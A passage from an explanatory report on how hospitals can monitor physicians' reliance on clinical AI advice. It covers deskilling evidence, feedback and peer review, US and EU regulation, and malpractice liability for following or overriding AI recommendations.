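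The study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason. The association remained after adjusting for other factors, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

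A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
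|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had the AI. After they lost it, their adjusted results were almost the same as in the first phase. Their unadjusted results looked better, but their patients in the last phase were older and so more likely to have polyps. The experienced group showed no clear change in any phase.

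The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced endoscopists in Norway, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the trial could have missed a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used such software, which could explain how they come to miss things.

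Other studies are more reassuring, though they also have weaknesses. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian researchers discuss, found that unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, but they might have improved anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but the comparison was retrospective and involved only six people.

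The evidence that AI erodes skill is therefore suggestive but limited, and findings about spotting polyps on video may not apply to diagnosing headaches. A department that keeps using its tool is in the same position as the Polish centres, so it should measure unaided performance while the tool is in use. It could do this with the first decisions it already collects. If these become less accurate over a year or two in similar patients, the department could schedule regular practice without the tool.

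### Retrain, redesign or withdraw?

How errors are spread across physicians often suggests their cause. If reviewers find 12 cases of over-reliance and two physicians account for 10 of them, the director should look at those physicians' patients, shifts and habits. If the 12 cases involve 11 physicians, retraining individuals is unlikely to help much.

| What reviewers find | Likely cause | Response |
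|---|---|---|
| A physician repeatedly accepts advice that colleagues reject in similar cases | A gap in knowledge, or a habit of not checking | Discuss the cases, then practise on test cases |
| Many physicians miss the same fact on the same screen | The display hides it or makes the advice look more certain than it is | Redesign the display |
| The advice is often wrong for one type of patient | The tool | Switch it off for those patients |
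| Errors cluster on crowded shifts | Workload, or too many alerts | Change staffing or reduce alerts |
| The advice does more harm than good across most patients | The tool | Withdraw it |

Test cases can help separate the first two causes. The director could give half the physicians the current banner and half a version that adds "medication list empty". If far more of the second group ask about blood thinners, the display is at least part of the problem.

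If most physicians miss an error, as in Ratwani's simulations, another reminder to be careful probably won't fix it. Hospitals may still be tempted to choose retraining because it is cheap and doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. Myers and two co-authors, in the article that Johns Hopkins Medicine summarises, want organisations to take on more of the work that individual physicians now do to evaluate AI output. They suggest giving physicians checklists for this evaluation, tracking outcomes to learn where the tool works well and badly, and telling physicians the results. Telling physicians that the head-injury tool often misses blood thinners would be much more useful than telling them to use clinical judgement.

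When deciding whether to withdraw a tool, a department should weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it causes. Suppose the department collects 1,200 first decisions in a year, and the tool's advice led physicians to correct 60 wrong ones and abandon 20 right ones, a net gain of 40 correct decisions. If most of the 60 corrections avoided an unnecessary scan but 5 of the 20 new errors were missed bleeds, the department might still reasonably withdraw the tool, or stop it from advising against scans.

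A department should act on some errors without waiting for a year of data. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI evaluation programme, points out in the same Healthcare Innovation report that AI can repeat an error across many patients before anyone recognises it. If a reviewer finds that an update has made the tool ignore blood thinners, the hospital should suspend the affected advice immediately and search the log for every patient who may have received it. At Duke, clinicians with AI expertise help review some of these events. They look for the root cause with the people accountable for the tool but reach their own conclusion.

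There is no accepted threshold for less obvious problems. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that it is still unclear which measures should trigger action, and recommends measuring over-reliance and loss of skill alongside the tool's performance. The department will have to set its own thresholds, and should do so before seeing the results, because people who like the tool could otherwise explain away poor results.

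### Does feedback change what physicians do?

Feedback usually improves practice a little. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), a systematic review, covers 292 randomised trials in which researchers measured health professionals' practice and gave them the results. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the most common targets were prescribing and test ordering.

Across 558 measures of practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

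Suppose the head-injury tool gives wrong advice 110 times a month and physicians follow it 55 times. If feedback helped them reject wrong advice 6 percentage points more often, they would follow it about 48 times. That would help, but correcting the tool so that it made half as many of these errors would help far more.

The way a department gives feedback seems to matter. Effects were larger in trials that:

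- gave people data on their own practice instead of their team's
- compared them with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a respected colleague they already knew
- combined written feedback with conversation
- included a specific plan for improvement.

Feedback that compared people with the average of their peers showed no clear benefit. Feedback worked better when people had more room to improve. To the reviewers' surprise, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they could reflect other differences between the trials. For example, researchers may have repeated feedback more often when a problem was hard to fix.

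The trials don't show whether feedback improves how physicians rely on AI. The review's evidence runs only to June 2020, and reliance is harder to give feedback on than prescribing. Physicians told to order fewer antibiotics know what to change, but those told that they over-rely on a tool might override it more often and reject good advice along with bad.

Penda's coaching included feedback on how clinicians responded to AI warnings, but no randomised group had the same tool without the feedback. The left-in-red rate also can't show whether clinicians got better at telling good advice from bad. A department could run a better test by giving feedback to a random half of its physicians and comparing both halves on the same test cases a few months later. The other half could get feedback afterwards.

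### Should each physician have a reliance score?

The best argument for individual scores is that feedback seems to work better when it is about the person's own practice. A department total also lets physicians assume the problem lies with someone else, as many of Penda's clinicians may have done before they saw their rankings. A hospital has a duty to notice if one physician is approving dangerous advice without reading it.

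The main argument against reliance scores for individual physicians is that they are usually based on too few cases to mean much. Pedersen and colleagues classed six of their 13 endoscopists as having lost skill and five as having gained it. One of the six found polyps in 22 of 96 colonoscopies before using AI (22.9%) and in 3 of 17 afterwards (17.6%). Finding a polyp in one more patient would have raised the second figure to 23.5% and turned the loss of skill into a slight gain. A reliance score based on a dozen cases would have the same problem.

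Scores also give physicians a reason to hide how they rely on AI. A physician who will lose standing over a bad RSR may record vague first decisions or consult an unapproved chatbot that leaves no log. Radiologists under-reported errors when departments scored them, and a department cannot review reliance without honest records.

The best compromise is probably to give physicians individual feedback without a score. Each physician would privately receive a few of their own cases with the reviewers' comments, the department's totals and one suggestion for what to do differently, ideally from a colleague they respect. That keeps most of what seemed to work in the Cochrane trials. Cases with a wider lesson, such as the man with the blood thinner, can go to a peer learning meeting without the physician's name.

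For OPPE, the routine monitoring of every physician, a department could record things the physician controls and the log measures well, such as whether they completed the first decisions the software asked for and whether they gave a reason when they overrode a serious warning. It could also include the share of a physician's reviewed decisions that met the standard of care, as long as it states the number of cases. It shouldn't include concordance or override rates, since neither measures quality.

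A pattern of unsafe care should lead to FPPE, whatever role the AI played. A department might open one if both reviewers independently found major deviations in three of a physician's cases within a year, or after a single case of extreme carelessness. The department could then send the physician's next 20 relevant cases to reviewers and set a date for deciding whether the concern remains. Before FPPE starts, the review lead should check how the physician's colleagues handled similar AI advice. If most of them made the same mistake, the hospital should fix the tool or its display first.

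### What happens after the launch

Hospitals often involve clinicians in testing a tool and then stop asking them about it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. The review team also published a six-point checklist covering governance from design to maintenance.

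Yesil doesn't give the review's title or authors, so readers can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism. Yesil also goes further than the evidence in concluding that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the studies didn't mention, especially if the researchers were mainly interested in accuracy. At Duke, clinical reviewers stay involved after launch.

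A better documented review, Evans (2026), examined 32 published frameworks for developing, evaluating and reporting on decision support tools that learn from data. None suggested involving clinicians in monitoring the tools after release. A hospital could follow these frameworks closely and still have no plan for reviewing how its physicians use the tools' advice.

Many hospitals also don't check their AI tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and 47.4% didn't evaluate its accuracy after deployment. A hospital that hasn't evaluated accuracy would have to use the first review cycle to establish how often the tool is right.

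## What do laws, regulators and professional bodies require?

None of the main US or EU rules requires a hospital to compare AI recommendations with what its physicians decide. Several require records that would help with such a comparison, and a few require a clinician to review the AI's output. Professional bodies expect physicians to justify how they respond to AI recommendations, but their policies aren't law.

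| Rule | Status | Whom it applies to | Does it cover the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Law | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | No |
| US certification of health record software | Law, for developers that seek certification | Software developers | Partly for rule-based advice, not for AI |
| US medical device law | Law | Mainly software makers | No |
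| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Law | Healthcare practitioners in Texas | No, but they must review records created with AI |
| EU AI Act | Law, not yet in application for medical devices | Makers of AI systems and the hospitals that use them | Partly, through logs and human oversight |
| Joint Commission physician review | Accreditation requirement | Accredited hospitals | Only if a department chooses to measure it |
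| Federation of State Medical Boards policy | Guidance | State boards and physicians | Partly, by asking physicians to justify decisions |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary | Healthcare organisations | Mostly covers the tool |
| ACR–SIIM practice parameter | Voluntary | Imaging practices | Mostly covers the tool |

### HIPAA's audit controls

HIPAA's Security Rule requires healthcare providers to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. They must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The purpose is to protect the data, for example by catching an employee who opens a neighbour's chart.

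The rule doesn't list what each log entry must contain, so a hospital could comply with a log that shows who opened the chart of the man with the headache but not what the software recommended. The rule requires policies and other required documentation to be kept for six years, but it doesn't expressly mention raw logs, so a department has to decide with its lawyers how long to keep records of AI advice.

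A physician who enters identifiable patient information into a personal chatbot account will usually violate HIPAA, because the hospital has no contract with the vendor to protect the data. Asking physicians to save these exchanges for review doesn't solve that problem.

### What certified software must record

The federal rule that comes closest to the comparison covers hospitals' patient record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that providers need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites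 2024 survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system.

In January 2024, ONC finalised a rule known as HTI-1, which set new requirements for decision support. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives the text. Certified software must let users give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, and let selected staff export that feedback in a form a computer can process. Each record must include at least:

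- the intervention, meaning the piece of decision support
- the action the user took
- any feedback the user gave
- the user, date and location.

ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding and modifying the advice as possible user actions. A developer that recorded all of these would give reviewers more detail than the two outcomes in the CDS Hooks message do.

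Certified software must let physicians record their response to some kinds of decision support, but the requirement doesn't cover "predictive" decision support, which is ONC's term for tools that learn relationships from training data. For example, a hospital might have one alert that follows a written guideline on head injuries and another that uses a model trained on past patients. The requirement covers only the first alert, even though the second is much harder for physicians to check.

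Even for evidence-based support, the record doesn't have to identify the patient, reproduce the exact advice or include the final order. It needs a date but not a time, so a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the advice appeared before or after the physician sent the patient home. The rule also requires only that the software have the function, not that physicians use it or that hospitals read what it exports.

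For predictive tools, HTI-1 focused on informing users. Certified software had to provide 31 fields for information such as the tool's intended patients, known risks, test performance, and whether it was meant to inform, augment or replace clinical decisions. ONC calls these fields "source attributes", and others compare them to a model card, a standard summary of how an AI model was built and tested.

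A peer reviewer could use this information. If the head-injury tool's description included a warning against using it for patients on blood thinners, a physician who followed the tool's advice not to scan such a patient would have a weaker defence. However, developers had to fill in the fields only for tools they supplied themselves, and could mark some information as unavailable, including how well the tool worked on local patients. They also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, and publish a summary of how they did so.

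### What HTI-5 changes

ONC published a further rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes the source-attribute and risk-management requirements.

In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC planned to renumber the paragraph on the feedback function but not delete it. The National Law Review reports that the final rule retains the feedback requirement for evidence-based support, now as § 170.315(b)(11)(ii)(B). There is still no equivalent requirement for predictive AI.

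ONC gave several reasons for the removals in its proposal. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed one. It had estimated that better information about AI would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, but it found no evidence that this was happening. Developers also complained that the rule covered them but not the many other companies making similar AI. ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

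The lack of evidence that anyone used the information is a weak argument, because hospitals had had it for less than a year and nobody had to publish how often staff looked at it. One person who reads a tool's description before a hospital buys it could also protect thousands of patients, even if no physician ever opens it. The complaint about uneven coverage is stronger, because a physician can get the same bad advice from a chatbot that the certification programme doesn't cover. But neither argument is a reason not to record how physicians respond to AI.

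The American Hospital Association welcomed many of ONC's steps to reduce regulation (AHA, 2026). But according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, it asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, along with 13 privacy and security requirements that ONC also wanted to drop. It warned that removing the privacy and security requirements could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians similarly objected that, without standard disclosures about AI, they would have to do more of the vetting themselves.

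ONC kept the privacy and security requirements, which matter for audit trails. One of them, quoted by the US trial lawyers' association (AAJ, 2026), requires that the technology be unable to change, overwrite or delete the actions it has recorded, and able to detect whether anyone has altered the log. Reviewers can trust a log more when it has these protections, but the protections don't add missing information about AI advice.

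HTI-5 also relaxes usability testing for certified software. ONC had expected developers to test the new feedback function with users, but developers will now only have to attest that they followed the safety-related design requirements. A department should try the function before relying on it, since physicians are unlikely to give feedback through a screen that is hard to use.

Hospitals can still use contracts to get much of what HTI-5 no longer requires. ONC points out that developers can keep functions that certification no longer requires. When a hospital buys or renews an AI tool, it could ask for a description of the patients the tool is meant for, notice of every new version, and an export that links each recommendation to the patient, the time and the physician's response. ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in innovation instead of cutting prices, so a discount is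 unlikely. Legal 500 reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

### The FDA's condition that clinicians can check the basis

The FDA regulates some decision support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
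2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

The conditions are binding law. The guidance that the FDA issued in January 2026 explains how the agency interprets them, but isn't binding.

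The FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth condition by describing the intended patients, the information the tool needs, how its logic works and the evidence behind it. The software should also flag missing or unusual information about the patient. For the man with the headache, that would mean alerting the physician that the medication list was empty. The FDA generally doesn't consider the condition met when the decision is urgent, because the physician may not have time to check the recommendation. An emergency department's head-injury tool may therefore be a regulated device even if it comes with a good explanation of how it works.

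The condition concerns what the software lets physicians do, not what they actually do, so a tool can qualify for the exemption even if every physician accepts its advice without reading the explanation. Chanda and colleagues' experiment with citations suggests that even reading the explanation may not be enough.

Device law separately requires hospitals to report, within 10 working days, any death or serious injury that a regulated device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The duty covers user error, so a hospital must still report when the physician should have caught the tool's mistake. A review of reliance could uncover such a case, so the review lead needs to know whom to tell. The duty doesn't apply to physicians' offices or to software that isn't a device.

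### State laws that require human review

Texas has one of the most direct state laws on AI advice. Since September 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, provided they review all records created with AI. The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they are using AI in this way.

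The law doesn't require a practitioner to record a first decision or to say whether they agreed with the AI. A Texas physician who carefully corrects an AI-drafted note could comply without leaving any record of what the draft recommended. The hospital would have to keep the original draft so that it could be compared with the corrected note.

Other states' laws cover narrower situations:

- **Illinois** bars licensed therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless they review and approve them. The 2025 law leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional.
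- **California's Senate Bill 1120**, in force since January 2025, binds health insurers. Only a physician or another qualified professional can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer can't leave that decision to an algorithm.
- **California's Assembly Bill 3030** covers clinical messages to patients that clinics and physicians' offices write with generative AI. The message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

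The exemption in Assembly Bill 3030 applies when a message has been reviewed, however good the review was. In the simulations Ratwani described, most physicians still missed the error in the draft. To find out whether review works, a department has to check some of the messages itself.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It puts duties on the provider of an AI system, usually the company that makes it, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale and systems that triage emergency patients.

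The duties aren't in application yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

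Until then, hospitals can use the Act as a guide to what they will need. EU medical device law already applies in the meantime.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for peer review, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed might not be found for years.

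The Act doesn't say that a medical system's log must include the physician's response, so a tool could probably comply without recording whether the physician agreed with it. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs, unlike those of medical systems, must record when someone used the system, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

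Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

**Hospitals' duties.** Under Article 26, a hospital will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
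- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor how the system works, and report risks and serious incidents.

For the head-injury tool, the duty on input data could give a hospital a reason to fix empty medication lists. The duty to monitor could also include checking how often physicians follow wrong advice, especially if the provider's instructions call for it. But the Act doesn't explicitly require hospitals to measure over-reliance or review individual physicians. A hospital could train its staff about automation bias and assign someone to oversight without ever finding out how often its physicians accept bad advice.

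### Accreditation and professional guidance

US law requires the medical staff of any hospital that takes part in Medicare to appraise its members periodically. Many hospitals show that they meet Medicare's conditions through Joint Commission accreditation, which requires ongoing and focused professional practice evaluation (OPPE and FPPE). Accreditation is voluntary, but this makes OPPE and FPPE hard to avoid in practice. Departments choose their own OPPE data, so a hospital can pass without examining how its physicians rely on AI advice. If a department adopts a measure of that reliance for OPPE, it must collect and review the data as its own policy says.

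The Joint Commission has also issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. Their *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from September 2025, covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias, and training. The two organisations announced that playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

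Most of the seven areas concern the tool and how the hospital manages it. A review of how physicians rely on the tool fits most naturally under quality monitoring, because a hospital can't explain a change in patients' outcomes from the tool's accuracy alone. But a hospital could follow the guidance by tracking accuracy without looking at what physicians did with the advice.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians, comes closest to addressing peer review. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and accountable for any resulting harm. The federation expects physicians to be able to explain why they followed or departed from an AI recommendation.

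The policy doesn't bind physicians directly. State boards decide whether to adopt it, but they can already discipline a physician for poor care under state law, whatever part AI played. Recording the reasons for following or rejecting an AI recommendation needn't take long. One sentence in the note, such as "no blood thinners, normal examination, scan not needed", would help both the physician and the reviewer.

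The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. The college describes its practice parameters as educational tools, not inflexible rules, and doesn't intend them to set a legal standard of care.

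## Can the records be used against the physician or the hospital?

Yes, a patient who sues can usually obtain the record of what the tool advised and what the physician did, and either side can use it. US law often protects a peer review committee's analysis of the same case, but the protection varies by state and depends on how the hospital organises the review.

### How a malpractice claim tests a decision

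A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Whether the physician breached the duty depends on the standard of care. In the US, each side hires expert witnesses to argue about that standard, and a jury decides whom to believe. The jury may hear what the AI recommended, but the recommendation doesn't set the standard.

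Suppose the man with the headache sues. His lawyer could use the log to show that the software recommended a CT scan, and that the physician looked at the advice for 12 seconds and sent him home. The physician's lawyer could use the same log to show that the physician made a plan before the advice appeared, then opened the advice and gave a reason for rejecting it. That reason doesn't mention blood thinners, which weakens the defence. The empty medication list might lead the man to sue the hospital too. The log can't show whether a scan that afternoon would have revealed the bleeding, which may have started after he went home.

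A log of accepted advice can also help either side. It may show that a mistake began with the tool, which matters if the physician or patient wants the vendor to pay. But Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from a South African insurance perspective, warns that following AI advice doesn't automatically meet the standard of care. A physician who skips an examination because the AI indicated it was unnecessary is especially exposed to a claim.

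Few cases have tested this. The closest is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a wrongful death claim by the widow of Joshua Sampson, who had been screened for heart disease at a clinic that used HeartWise's software. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the physicians had followed the software's output. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the software licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans, and the developer was not held liable. The court reversed another part of the judgment, so the case continued. Because it concerned physicians who followed software, it offers little guidance on those who override it.

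### What mock juries decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react to an override. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented cases in which a radiologist missed something on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One patient had bleeding in the brain and suffered irreversible damage, and the other had lung cancer and died.

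The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist didn't use AI. In the others, the AI either found nothing or flagged the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the share who sided with the patient in four of the versions. The figures come from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

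| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| The AI also found nothing, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(The lung cancer figures for the first two rows are 63.5% and 65.2%. 2 Minute Medicine gives 65.2% for the version where the AI also found nothing, but it reverses the matching brain bleed figures in one place, so the order is uncertain.)

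The AI's flag clearly hurt the radiologist, but its all-clear didn't clearly help, because the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Hindsight may explain part of the flag's effect. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI flag probably makes this worse, because the AI pointed out the abnormality to the radiologist before the patient came to harm.

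Participants who were told the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists, including those who had disagreed with the AI. This is reasonable. If a tool flags 100 scans and 80 of the flags are false alarms, a radiologist who rejects one will usually be right. A jury that hears about only one rejected flag cannot know that, but a hospital that measures its tool's accuracy can give the jury the error rate.

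The same group then tested whether a second reading of the scan reduces perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants in the experiment, published in March 2026, read about another brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In this case, a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

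The second radiologist formed an independent opinion and also looked twice, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered to jurors. Either way, a hospital would need a time-stamped record of the first decision to prove that the first reading took place. The extra reading takes time. The experiment also didn't cover scans where the AI missed the bleed.

Mock juries can show which facts change people's minds, but they don't predict how often physicians will lose. The participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, watch lawyers challenge them and deliberate together. Most real claims settle before a jury decides them. The experiments also covered only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the patient was harmed, but a physician who correctly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to face a claim over it.

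### Would a medical expert judge differently?

In Germany, judges decide malpractice claims, and they rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared how potential US jurors and German physicians judge the same decision. In its invented case, a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice.

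Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| What the physician did | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
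| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

US adults rated the physician 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when the physician gave the standard dose. The physician was therefore rated lowest for rejecting advice to give the standard dose, which meant departing from both the AI and usual practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings were similar whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 2,000 US adults.

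The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Medical expertise therefore may not remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, though, so the typical participant considered even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not have had the experience of the experts whom courts appoint.

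Under the German civil code, if a medically necessary step should be in the patient's file but isn't, the court presumes that the physician didn't take it unless the physician proves otherwise. For example, a physician who asked about blood thinners but didn't write it down would have to prove that they asked.

### Which records the patient can obtain

Nearly every US state has a law that keeps at least some peer review records out of malpractice cases, because physicians are unlikely to criticise a colleague frankly if a patient's lawyer can read what they wrote. States differ on which committees and documents qualify. Florida's protection is unusually weak, because since 2004 its constitution has given patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. Federal courts may decline to apply a state's protection to claims under federal law, such as a discrimination claim by a physician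 who lost privileges.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can add a second layer of protection. It protects "patient safety work product", such as an analysis that a hospital prepares for and reports to a patient safety organisation. These organisations are outside bodies that collect such analyses and help hospitals learn from them. The Act also protects deliberations within the hospital's own system for preparing these reports.

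The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, other original records, or information the hospital keeps separately for another purpose. If a hospital sends a copy of its AI log to a patient safety organisation, the original remains available to the patient. State laws generally make a similar distinction. The software's recommendation to scan the man with the headache is a fact about his care, so it doesn't become secret when a committee reads it. A reviewer's comment that the physician should have asked about blood thinners is the kind of opinion these laws protect.

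There is little case law on AI logs, but courts have ordered hospitals to disclose ordinary audit trails. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), for example, a New York appeals court required a hospital to produce the audit trail for part of a patient's stay because it could provide information about the care he received after surgery. A log of AI advice about the patient would probably be at least as relevant. A request for all of a physician's overrides is easier to oppose, since it involves other patients' privacy and may have little to do with the case. It becomes harder to oppose if the patient claims that the hospital knew about a pattern of unsafe decisions and did nothing.

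The table shows how a US court might treat each hospital record, although this depends on the state and on how the hospital created the record.

| Record | Can the patient usually obtain it? |
|---|---|
| AI recommendation, times, first decision, override reason and final order | Yes |
| Reviewers' scores and comments, made for a qualifying committee | Usually not |
| Minutes of that committee's discussion | Usually not |
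| Routine report on the tool's accuracy, made to manage the software | Often |
| A director's email to a colleague about the case, outside the review process | Often |

To keep the two kinds of record apart, the hospital should name the committee and its purpose in a written policy before anyone selects cases. Reviewers work from a copy of the clinical log and store their scores in the committee's own system. Labeling a clinical log "peer review" won't protect it. Reviewers don't write their conclusions in the patient's chart or discuss them in ordinary email. If they discover a fact that the patient's other clinicians need, such as an unrecorded blood thinner, someone adds it to the chart.

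Sharing the records with the vendor can also weaken their legal protection, so the hospital should instead send a separate technical report, written on the assumption that a patient's lawyer might read it.

Secrecy can also hurt the defence. If the hospital's only figures on false alarms are in a protected analysis, it may be unable to show them to a jury, even though error rates helped radiologists in Bernstein's experiments. It is therefore better to measure the tool's accuracy as part of routine management and keep the judgements about individual physicians in the committee's file.

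Once a hospital reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records, including logs, even if its normal schedule would delete them. A court can penalise a hospital that doesn't, and jurors may assume any missing logs were damaging.

### Does logging make physicians careful or defensive?

The case for logging is that it discourages physicians from accepting or dismissing advice without reading it, and lets a physician who overrode a tool for good reasons prove it. Without a log, a physician accused of ignoring a warning may have to rely on memory alone.

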